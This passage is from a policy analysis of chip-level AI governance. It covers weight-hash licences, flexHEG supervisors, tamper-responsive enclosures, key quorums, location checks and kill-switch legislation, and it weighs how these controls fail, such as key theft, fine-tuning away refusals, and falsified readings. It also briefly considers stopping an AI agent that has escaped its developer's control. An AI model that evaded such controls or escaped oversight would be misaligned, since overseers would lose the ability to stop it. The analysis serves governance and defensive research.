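- A fine-tuned copy of Model A. A little extra training has removed its tendency to refuse dangerous requests.
- A re-compressed copy of Model A. It stores each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 and gives nearly the same answers.
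- Model B, an unrelated model with the same number of layers and the same matrix sizes.

The table compares a hash check with two looser checks that might seem more convenient.

| File | Exact hash | Sizes and types of calculation | Closeness of the weights to Model A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Fine-tuned copy | Refuses | Accepts | Probably accepts |
| Re-compressed copy | Refuses | Probably refuses, because the number format differs | Accepts if the tolerance is wide enough |
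| Model B | Refuses | Accepts | Refuses |

The hash check rejects all three. This is correct for the fine-tuned copy and Model B, which nobody has approved. Rejecting the re-compressed copy is a false alarm, but the authoriser can correct it by testing that file and adding its hash to the licence.

Checking only the sizes and types of calculation allows the dangerous copy and the unknown model to run but probably stops the harmless copy, which is the opposite of what the authoriser wants.

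Comparing the weights themselves does not solve the problem either. Suppose the weights lie between −1 and 1. Four bits allow 16 evenly spaced values, about 0.13 apart, so re-compression can move a weight by nearly 0.07. If fine-tuning moved no weight by more than 0.01, any tolerance wide enough to accept the re-compressed copy would also accept the fine-tuned one. Fine-tuning can still affect the model much more than re-compression does, because it changes the weights in a deliberate direction, while rounding errors mostly cancel out.

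Ansari gives a related reason for checking a model's identity. Fine-tuning can remove a model's built-in refusals, but an attestation of the weights will reflect the change.

However, the hash has to cover the whole model. Developers often distribute fine-tuning as a small extra file that the serving software combines with the original weights, and the original file would still match its hash. So the licence would also have to name an approved serving program, and that program would have to reject unapproved additions.

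#### Binding the weights to approved chips

*Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) suggests encrypting a model so that only particular chips can decrypt and run it. If the developer released Model A in this form, the unencrypted weights would exist only on the developer's systems and inside the approved chips. The operator could not fine-tune or re-compress the model elsewhere, because both require the unencrypted weights. Someone who stole the encrypted file could not run it on an ungated chip.

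Encryption does not stop the chip from running Model B if the operator already has its weights. The chip blocks Model B only because the licence does not list it. A government that wanted to control both models would need encryption to prevent Model A from running on unapproved chips, and the list to prevent approved chips from running other models.

A single failure does more damage when the control has to keep something secret. Petrie and Aarne note that an attacker may have to alter thousands or millions of accelerators to evade a licensing scheme, but perhaps only one to steal data. Anyone who extracted Model A from one chip could run it on any available ungated chip.

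### How flexHEG would supervise a chip

A hash identifies what a chip loads, but flexHEG's guarantee processor, which shares an enclosure with the accelerator, would also follow the work as it happens. In the strongest version, all data and instructions pass through an "interlock" that this processor controls. A job would go roughly as follows:

1. The operator's software declares the operations it intends to run, either all at once or as the work proceeds.
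2. The guarantee processor checks the declaration against its current rules, and the interlock admits the job if it complies.
3. While the accelerator works, the guarantee processor recalculates a random sample of the results to check that the accelerator is doing what the software declared.
4. The interlock encrypts the output so that only approved recipients can read it.
5. The guarantee processor signs a short certificate, for example that a model with a certain hash used fewer than a certain number of operations.

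The certificate lets a developer prove compliance without revealing how its model works. Declaring every operation in advance suits a model that always performs the same steps, but a mixture-of-experts model sends each token through different parts of the network depending on the token's content, so the software would have to declare operations as it went along.

The guarantee processor could be far less powerful than the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne suggest that it should be able to repeat the work of one of the 192 arithmetic blocks in a Blackwell GPU. If it rechecked a random 1 in 192 results, it would have about a 0.5% chance of catching a single false result, but a 99.5% chance of catching at least one if the operator falsified 1,000.

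Keeping a full record of the work would be harder. Petrie and Aarne assume that each accelerator runs about 10 kernels a second and that each kernel takes a kilobyte to describe, so 100,000 accelerators would generate a gigabyte of records every second. Inference could produce far more. El-Hadedy's small test model needed 210 jobs per pass, so a chip making 50 passes a second would run 10,500 jobs a second, about a thousand times Petrie and Aarne's figure. Compression would help, because much the same sequence repeats for every token, but the design would have to include it from the start.

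#### Adding up work across chips

To enforce a limit on a whole training run, the guarantee processors would have to combine their counts without counting anything twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. If each chip kept only a running total, chip A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000 instead of 3,000. In Petrie and Aarne's scheme, every chip keeps a separate entry for each chip that has contributed and updates an entry only when it receives a higher count. At 28 bytes per entry, a list for a million chips takes about 28 megabytes.

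The count would still be wrong if the operator could pass off the results of an earlier run as ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne would therefore require an auditor to inspect outside data or confirm that it had existed for some time, perhaps three months. Because chatbots must answer prompts promptly, they would let small amounts of data through without this check and keep a running total.

A 2,000-token prompt takes up about 8 kilobytes, so a busy service handling 1,000 prompts a second takes in 8 megabytes a second, or a terabyte in about a day and a half. A limit on incoming data loose enough for ordinary customers would therefore also let in the weights of a very large model. A cap on each chip's daily operations avoids this problem because it does not depend on where the data came from.

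#### Where to put the supervisor

Building the guarantee processor into the accelerator would give it the most reliable data. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chipmakers would need one to four years to change their leading designs, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The whole transition would therefore take 3.7 to 7.9 years.

For a quicker version that outsiders could develop, they favour the network interface controller, which connects a server to the rest of the data centre. Operators can already replace it with one from another manufacturer, and all traffic between servers passes through it, so it is well placed to monitor a large training run.

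The network controller is less well placed to monitor inference. A model that fits on one server sends little through it except prompts and answers. The weights might pass through once, when the server loads them, but they could also come from a local drive. The controller could read the accelerator's memory directly, although Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated operator might falsify those readings in transit. For rules about inference, the processor therefore needs to be on or beside the accelerator, which takes longer.

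#### The cost of mediating the traffic

If the interlock encrypts data, the cost depends on how much data passes through it. Petrie and Aarne estimate about 75 operations for each byte and compare the total with an H100's peak of 1.98 × 10^15 simple operations a second:

- Link to the host and network: 128 × 10^9 bytes per second × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10^15) ≈ 0.5%
- Links to other GPUs: 900 × 10^9 × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10^15) ≈ 3%
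- Main memory: 3,000 × 10^9 × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10^15) ≈ 11%

An enclosure that included the memory would avoid the largest overhead, because data could travel between the memory and the chip unencrypted. The other overheads seem tolerable, and are in the same range as the losses Asad and Grunseid measured for well-configured confidential inference. But the estimate covers only the arithmetic of encryption, not the delay to each message or the work of checking rules.

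Petrie and Aarne suggest that operators might accept an extra 1–2% of cost in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% with strong political support.

#### The enclosure

A tamper-evident enclosure is enough to verify what a chip has done. But if a rule must hold even after a government openly abandons an agreement, the enclosure has to disable the accelerator before anyone can reach the guarantee processor.

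One tamper-responsive design has a fine mesh of wires in its walls. Cutting the mesh changes its electrical resistance, which triggers the response. The response could be a burst of excess voltage from charged capacitors, which manufacturers could add to existing products. New chips could instead permanently alter thousands or millions of tiny fuses spread among their circuits.

Accelerators produce so much heat that they are harder to enclose than the small security modules that already use such methods. A B200 can give off 1,200 watts. Petrie and colleagues calculated that a 700-watt chip would run about 42 °C hotter if its heat had to pass through two centimetres of copper. Openings for air or liquid solve that problem but may give an attacker a way in. The designers suggest filling the openings with metallised foam that blocks any straight path, or keeping the coolant in a sealed loop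 that passes its heat through the enclosure wall.

Sealed enclosures are also hard to repair. Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s stopped 466 times in 54 days, and confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected stops. If hardware caused even half of all stops, a sealed rack of 72 similar GPUs would have a fault about once every seven weeks. A restart might clear some of these faults, but engineers could not replace a part without breaking the seal. Smaller enclosures would limit the loss from each fault, or designers could include spare accelerators from the start.

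#### Changing the rules

The guarantee processor would accept new rules only if enough designated parties, such as five of seven, had signed them. Petrie and Aarne suggest that adjusting a number within a set range could require fewer signatures than replacing the whole system.

This flexibility is the main advantage over rules wired into a chip, since nobody can predict which limits will make sense in five years. It also gives attackers more potential flaws to exploit, because a general-purpose processor that interprets complicated rules has more places for mistakes than a block that only counts cycles and checks signatures.

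#### What the designers concede, and what exists

In 2024, Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version of flexHEG was feasible but uncertain how secure it would be. They thought it unclear whether states could defeat the best secure enclosures. By April 2025, Petrie and Aarne thought states probably could, though the cost per device was hard to estimate. They also warned that a state that helped design or make the system might plant a subtle weakness in it. A supervisor added after manufacture, they wrote, could be easier to separate from its accelerator.

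The prototypes are much simpler than the full design. The 2024 proposal described work on an open-source proof of concept, built from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit. It was not meant to meet all the security requirements. The 2025 paper mentions an existing prototype that measures an accelerator's power use in detail from outside. Such a device could help corroborate other readings, but it only measures power, whereas the full design would control every instruction inside a tamper-responsive enclosure. In April 2026, Ansari still rated flexHEG's verifiable claims as requiring research and development, and cited an assessment that found no functional prototypes of on-chip mechanisms.

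Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG to be ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the largest planned data centres, but that date now looks very unlikely. Their estimates for the main research projects add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years, excluding integration and testing. That is a modest amount of work for a large chipmaker. They see more uncertainty in how easily the system would fit into current hardware and the software that AI companies use.

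### Rules that belong in software

Many rules about inference don't need any of this hardware. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari examined twenty mechanisms. Major providers already have the technology for fifteen of them, including metering tokens, filtering outputs, limiting how fast a customer can send requests and suspending accounts. Ansari expects two of the other five to be ready in two or three years, thinks two need substantial research and calls one speculative.

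Seven of the twenty have no counterpart in hardware:

- counting the tokens a model uses for reasoning
- signing its requests to use tools
- recording which documents it consulted
- making its reasoning available for inspection
- filtering its output
- restricting the actions it may take
- running its tools in an isolated environment

Most of these rules refer to words, documents or actions, which the serving software handles directly. For example, a bank might let an AI agent read customers' accounts but not transfer money. The software can enforce this by rejecting any request the agent makes to the transfer system. The chip does almost the same calculation whether the model writes "read" or "transfer".

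The software controls work best against ordinary customers. Ansari rated each one against twelve kinds of adversary, defined by three levels of resources and four roles: the model's developer, the organisation that runs it, its users and anyone who fine-tunes it. Thirteen of the twenty controls were adequate against a user with few resources, but only three were adequate against a user with a state's resources.

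Seventeen of the twenty controls were inadequate against a state that runs the model itself, because the provider's accounts, filters and quotas don't cover the state's own data centre. The other three, attested inference, signed tool requests and rate limits, offered partial protection. That may overstate the protection from rate limits. Ansari reasons that the state would still need a provider's platform to reach commercial scale, but a state with enough chips of its own would not.

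These ratings are one researcher's judgements. A second person rechecked seven of the readiness ratings, agreeing on five and rating the other two one step more cautiously, but did not recheck the ratings against adversaries. Still, the ratings for a state running its own model are low because a provider cannot filter requests it never receives.

A chip can best help enforce a rule about content by keeping the right software in place. If a licence specifies a serving program that includes an output filter, deleting the filter changes the program's hash and the chip will not run it. The filter should be separate from the model. Ansari notes that fine-tuning can remove refusals trained into the weights, while a separate filter can survive unless the adversary also controls the platform. A gate that allowed only the specified serving program would deny the adversary that control on gated chips,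 but the same model would still run without the filter on an ungated chip.

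## Who holds the keys, and what has been deployed or legislated

A chip accepts permission from anyone who can produce the right signature, whatever rule it enforces. One private key, a number short enough to write on paper, can therefore control a million chips on several continents. Nothing else in the system would do as much damage if it were stolen, lost or misused.

A thief who copied the authoriser's private key could sign a licence for any chip, with any allowance, without opening the chip's package. If the matching public key is built into the circuits, as in Petrie's 2025 design, no update can replace it, and the stolen key will work for as long as that generation of chips is in use. If the public key is stored in firmware, the manufacturer can issue an update that replaces it, but operators who want to use the stolen key will not install the update.

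If the authoriser accidentally destroyed its only copy of the key, every chip would stop once its last licence ran out. Backups reduce that risk but make theft more likely. If each copy has a 1% chance of being stolen over the life of the chips, the chance that at least one of four copies in separate vaults is stolen is nearly 4%.

Even the rightful keyholder can misuse the keys by refusing to renew licences because of a trade dispute, a bribe or an order from a domestic court. The chips will then stop just as they would for a genuine violation.

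### Any two of three

One remedy is to give three separate authorities one key each and have the chip accept a licence only if at least two of them have signed it. In the table, each key is assumed to have a 1% chance of theft and a 1% chance of loss, all independent.

| Signatures the chip requires | Chance that a thief can sign licences | Chance that nobody can sign them |
|---|---|---|
| One, from a single authority | 1% | 1% |
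| Any one of three | 3% | 0.0001% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| All three | 0.0001% | 3% |

Requiring only one of three signatures protects well against lost keys but badly against stolen ones, and requiring all three does the reverse. Requiring two of three improves on a single key by a factor of more than 30 against both loss and theft. It also keeps any one authority from stopping a chip by refusing to sign for political reasons, because the other two can still license it.

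Requiring signatures from two of three authorities takes little extra circuitry. A chip can store three public keys and check the two signatures one after the other on the same circuit. At about 256 bits per key and one transistor per bit, the two additional keys would add roughly 500 transistors to each of Petrie's 40,000-transistor security blocks. Alternatively, two of the authorities can use a threshold signature scheme to jointly compute one ordinary signature. The chip then needs no change, but it keeps no evidence of which two took part.

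The figures in the table depend heavily on the three authorities being independent. If all three bought the same signing equipment, and there were a 0.5% chance that one flaw exposed every key, the risk of theft would be about 0.53%, so the scheme would only halve the risk of using a single key. Three agencies of one government are not independent either, since the government could give them all the same instruction.

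A quorum also does not protect against deception, because a front company whose paperwork convinces one authority will probably convince the second, particularly if both consult the same registry. In a firmware design, the manufacturer also holds the key that signs firmware. It could bypass the quorum by signing firmware that omits the licence check, so the same authorities would have to countersign firmware too.

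How to choose the authorities is much less settled than the cryptography. Ansari reports that flexHEG's designers suggested requiring approval from all or a majority of a set of governments. Ansari found no prototype for a related idea, joint approval of large training runs, and no settled answer on who should sign, how to manage the keys or how much delay the extra step would add.

### A separate key for each batch

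Another remedy is to limit what any one key can unlock. If a manufacturer divided a million chips into 100 batches of 10,000 and gave each batch its own key, a thief with one key could license only the 10,000 chips in that batch, and losing a key would stop only that batch.

But batching does not reduce the number of chips a thief can expect to unlock. If a single key controls a million chips and has a 1% chance of being stolen, the expected number is 10,000. Splitting the chips evenly among 100 keys, each with the same risk, leaves that number unchanged but raises the chance that at least one key is stolen to 63%. Batching therefore trades a small chance of total failure for a large chance of partial failure. That trade is good for a rule against training at the largest scale but poor for a rule about inference, because 10,000 unlocked chips can run a great many copies of a forbidden model.

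Combining the two remedies works better. With 100 batches and a two-of-three quorum for each, the chance that a thief unlocks any batch falls to about 3%, and unlocking one batch still yields only 10,000 chips. The authorities would have to protect 300 keys, however. If each authority kept its 100 keys on one signing server, an intruder who broke into two servers could unlock every batch, so batching adds much protection only if the keys are kept physically apart. Frequent renewals make it harder to keep them apart, since each key must be available whenever its chips need a licence.

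Using a different key for each batch also complicates manufacturing. A key built into the circuits comes from a photomask, one of the patterned plates used to print a chip, so each batch would need at least one different mask. Burning the key into fuses after fabrication avoids this, but an attacker could then target the fuses.

Neither remedy makes abuse impossible. Two authorities acting together can still switch off anyone's chips, and a party that controls every batch still has control of all the chips.

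### The case for built-in controls, and three objections

Supporters see on-chip controls as a way to restrict fewer buyers. CNAS argues that today's export controls must be far-reaching to be effective, which costs US firms sales and alienates partner countries. If diverted chips stopped working, governments could allow sales to many customers whom blanket rules exclude. Restricted chips also still reach China despite the existing rules. C4ADS (2026), a report from a Washington research group, traces NVIDIA chips there through university purchases, shipments via Southeast Asia and a chip importer worth $4.6 billion.

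CNAS also rejects the comparison with a secret back door. Its operating licence would be openly documented, much like a product key for software, and would not require the chip to reveal what its user was doing. Governments could mandate the mechanism now and leave it unused until they needed it. That option is attractive to a government planning for emergencies, but buyers would have to trust every future holder of the key.

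NVIDIA took the opposite position on 5 August 2025 in a blog post by its chief security officer, David Reber, called "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." Reber argued that a built-in way to disable a chip is a deliberate vulnerability. The chips run in hospitals, banks and power systems, he said, and a government cannot keep such a switch to itself once hackers and hostile states know it exists. He compared this to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake, and contrasted it with features the owner chooses to use, such as remotely wiping a lost phone.

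This objection is strongest against a single key and a hidden command, and weaker against a published design with a quorum, where an attacker has to obtain two keys. Reber also overlooks that NVIDIA already signs the firmware its GPUs run, so it could release a version that restricts them, as it did with cryptocurrency mining in 2021. The objection still has some force, because a customer can refuse to install such a release but cannot refuse a lease that is already in the chip.

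On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20, a chip it had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. The regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips and American experts' claims that tracking and remote-shutdown technology was mature. NVIDIA denied that its chips had back doors, and the regulator published no evidence of any.

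The suspicion was still reasonable in one respect, because a Chinese buyer could not open an H20 and confirm that it had no mechanism to prevent unlicensed booting. The buyer had to take the word of a seller subject to US law. Nearly three months earlier, Reuters had reported that Bill Foster, an Illinois congressman and former particle physicist, planned a bill to track chips and prevent unlicensed ones from booting. Foster said that much of the tracking technology was already in NVIDIA's products, and independent experts agreed.

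States friendly to the United States may worry too. If a country's banks, hospitals and ministries ran on 50,000 imported chips with 8.2-day leases, the foreign authoriser could stop every chip within about a week during a tariff dispute by not renewing the leases. It might never do so, because the threat alone would affect the negotiations. Ansari calls the main objection to remote disablement political rather than technical, and expects many states to find the concentration of power unacceptable.

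If that country held one of three keys, the other two authorities could still outvote it. If it had sole control of the key for its own chips, that would settle the worry, but the gate would no longer restrain it. A compromise is to hand over several months of licences in advance. With 90 days in reserve, the country would have time to negotiate or find other chips, but a refusal by the authoriser would take 90 days to work. No arrangement can fully protect a state from the authoriser and also let the authoriser stop it quickly.

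### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act included only the first half of Foster's two-part plan. The bill, which eight lawmakers from both parties introduced in the House on 15 May 2025, would have required chipmakers to equip chips with location-verification technology before export, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). It would not have required a chip to stop working if it was found in an unauthorized country.

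Later drafts kept this limit. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the think tank CSIS, describes a draft that prohibited features able to disable a chip without due process and left more invasive measures, such as slowing chips down, to a feasibility study. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 does not require a technical measure. Its definition of a "chip security mechanism", quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, including periodic audits at the customer's premises. The Commerce Department would choose among them and would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. If Commerce allowed it, an exporter could therefore comply without changing the chip.

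Rehman objects that periodic audits give smugglers time to move chips before inspectors arrive, and would prefer random audits. The objection is fair, since inspectors visited the Malaysian data centre in the smuggling case and the chips left for China afterwards.

#### How a chip can show where it is

In the main technical option for checking a chip's location, a trusted server sends the chip a nonce, the chip signs and returns it, and the server times the exchange. Because the reply cannot travel faster than light, the delay puts an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server.

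If the Malaysian chips had been in Kuala Lumpur, as their paperwork indicated, a server in the same city might have had an answer in 2 milliseconds. Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometres away, so a reply from there would have taken at least 17:

- 2 × 2,500 km = 5,000 km
- 5,000 km ÷ 300,000 km per second ≈ 0.017 seconds

An operator can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its answers, but cannot make it seem nearer. The method assumes that the chip's signing key cannot leave the chip. If somebody extracted the key, a computer in Kuala Lumpur could answer in the chip's place.

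Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. In September 2026, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, published a fuller assessment, *Tracking AI Chips*. It judges the cost feasible but "non-trivial" and prefers this method to the alternatives, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. It recommends a testing period before any single method becomes compulsory, and a certified third party to run the servers. It also warns that the method has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. CSET expects the system to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, a more modest aim than stopping them.

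#### Whether it is feasible

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Trade associations have also argued that the technology needs validation at global scale first. This argument has some merit, because a test on a few chips reveals little about false alarms. A system that wrongly flagged 0.1% of five million chips would give inspectors 5,000 false leads in a single round of checks.

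NVIDIA's representatives seem to have been more confident in private. Foster told MIT Technology Review, in an interview published on 12 November 2026, that their reaction to such safeguards was "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster added that the company never put this in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises the interview.

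Foster is a cosponsor of the bill, and this is one side's memory of unrecorded conversations, so it would be weak evidence on its own. But NVIDIA has built something similar. *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* describes an optional software service that estimates a chip's location from the delay in communicating with NVIDIA's servers. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the bill, says that NVIDIA itself called software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop" and that prototypes already work on H100s. The association's doubts about scale may still be right, but "infeasible" looks too strong for the basic method. The committee's text also calls only for techniques that are feasible and appropriate on the date of enactment.

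Wccftech reported that customers could choose whether to install NVIDIA's location software, but NVIDIA has since gone further on its own. By 30 November 2026, it was requiring cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in AI chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software to prove where their GPUs were (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). This lets NVIDIA check where a chip is, but making the chip stop working if it cannot verify its location would take another step, which Ansari calls region locking.

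In early December 2026, the Chip Security Act was not law but was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the annual defence bill. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed a group of chip measures for it, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Foster intends to return to the missing half of the original plan in 2027, with a bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU and a check of that licence before the chip could connect. Of these proposals, that bill comes closest to requiring an execution gate.

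### Kill-switch bills and orders

Other proposals, which followed a summer of incidents with misbehaving AI agents, would let officials halt a dangerous AI system. *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (James, July 2026) describes one that would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down a model, with fines of up to $20 million a day. It covers models that cost at least $100 million to train, a threshold based on the model rather than the hardware. A developer that runs its own service could comply with an order by changing its serving software.

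| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | Does it require anything in the chip? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Through a House committee; under negotiation for the defence bill | Not necessarily; it concerns location, and audits may be enough |
| Foster's licensing bill | Planned for 2027 | Probably, if the text follows Foster's description |
| Federal AI kill-switch bills | Proposed | No chip requirement in the reported terms; software could carry out a shutdown |
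| California's executive order | Issued on 18 September 2026 | No; a duty on chipmakers would need legislation |
| UK kill-switch proposal | Rejected by the government in September 2026 | No |

An executive order from California Governor Gavin Newsom aims to speed up independent oversight of AI and "advance the creation of" a kill switch. Such an order directs the state's own agencies, so it can start work on a switch but does not put one in any hardware.

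By contrast, the British government rejected calls for a kill switch, as Hale (2026) reports in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. The quotation in the title is about superintelligent systems built in the United States, and it illustrates a weakness of any national switch. Britain could halt models in British data centres, but it would have no authority over the same models in Virginia. A lease built into the chip could work across that border, but only if Britain held a key to American chips, which Washington would be unlikely to allow.

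Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argues that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would trigger a switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. Putting the switch in a chip leaves these questions open and makes them more urgent, because an operator can delay a software shutdown while appealing a mistaken order, but has no such option once a chip's licence has expired.

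### Where else to stop a model

The chip is one of several places to stop an AI system, and often not the best one. *AI Kill Switches*, an analysis by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji that CSET published in November 2026, distinguishes levels of intervention, from the hardware up to the software and the network. Each level has an owner who can carry out an order to intervene, and who may not be the model's developer. The action at each level can be narrow or broad. For example, a network operator can block one address or many, and a data centre operator can disconnect one chip or the whole building.

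| Where the stop happens | Who carries it out | What it may disrupt | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Internet or cloud provider | Other users of the blocked addresses | The model can do its harm locally, or has another route out |
| Cloud account | Cloud provider | One customer's services | The suspect owns the machines |
| Data-centre power | Operator of the building | Every service inside | The operator refuses |
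| Chip, disconnected by its operator | Operator | Work sharing that chip | The operator refuses, or other copies are running |
| Chip, through an expired lease | Authoriser | All work on the chip, unless it has a selective gate | Harm occurs before expiry, or the chip has no gate |

Feldgoise and colleagues mention disconnecting chips as a response to someone who misuses a commercial model, along with blocking the person's address or access to the model. Blocking is usually better for a single customer, because the provider can suspend one account in minutes. An 8.2-day lease may take more than a week to expire, and its expiry would also cut off every other customer on the chip.

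An agent that has escaped its developer's control is harder to stop. Feldgoise and colleagues expect that doing so would take several broad measures at once and more coordination. Someone has to find out where the agent is running, choose the least disruptive way to stop it, reach whoever can carry that out, and confirm afterwards that it worked. A lease helps only with reaching that person, and only if the agent is on chips that the authoriser can identify. If nobody knew which of 100,000 chips was running the agent, the authoriser would have to let the leases on all of them lapse.

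A lease is most useful when the operator, such as a smuggler or a hostile state, will not cooperate. The other stops in the table depend on a company or an official who is willing to act. The slowness of a lease matters least in this case, because there may be no other way to stop the chips.

### What could be in place, and when

Firmware is the fastest way to introduce a gate. A manufacturer can install a licence check on chips it has not yet shipped. Large cloud companies would probably accept one on chips they already have if the law required it, but smugglers would not.

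New circuits take much longer. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years of work, and Ansari adds four years for the chips to spread widely. If manufacturers began in January 2027, gated chips would be ready between mid-2028 and the start of 2031, and widespread between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

If the total computing power of NVIDIA's chips keeps doubling every 10 months, each year of delay before the first gated chip goes on sale multiplies the computing power of ungated chips by about 2.3.

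Ansari's second reason for haste is that a mandate is practical only while a few companies in a few allied countries make nearly all advanced chips, and that this concentration could weaken in about the time the engineering would take.

Ansari's April 2026 hardware survey rated each mechanism on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" means working systems or functional prototypes exist. "Near-term" means engineers know how to build the mechanism. "Requires R&D" means it is plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" means there is no clear way to build it.

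| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Cloud providers refusing access | Currently deployable |
| Physical inspection of data centres | Currently deployable |
| A register of chips and their owners | Near-term |
| Location checks by signal delay | Near-term in software; requires R&D for tamper-resistant hardware |
| Metering computation on the chip | Requires R&D |
| Off-switches in the circuits | Requires R&D |
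| Remote slowdown or disablement | Requires R&D technically; speculative politically |
| Approval of training runs by several governments | Speculative |

The highest ratings go to measures that rely on a company's cooperation or an inspector's visit. All the measures that would stop a chip against its operator's wishes are in the lower half. These ratings are one researcher's judgements from published work, and the one for off-switches may be slightly generous. Ansari's rule was to take the more cautious view where sources disagreed, but the survey also quotes an earlier study that called remote enforcement in hardware "highly speculative". That study predates Petrie's circuit-level design, which may justify the higher rating.

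No vendor is publicly known to have shipped an AI accelerator that stops or slows when a lease from an outside authority expires. CNAS notes that some commercial hardware already uses operating licences, and Intel On Demand unlocks optional processor features in a similar way. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence is a closer example because it covers AI chips and is now mandatory for some customers, but it is a monitoring service. By December 2026, a smuggled GPU might be easier to find than a year earlier, but it would still run at full speed.
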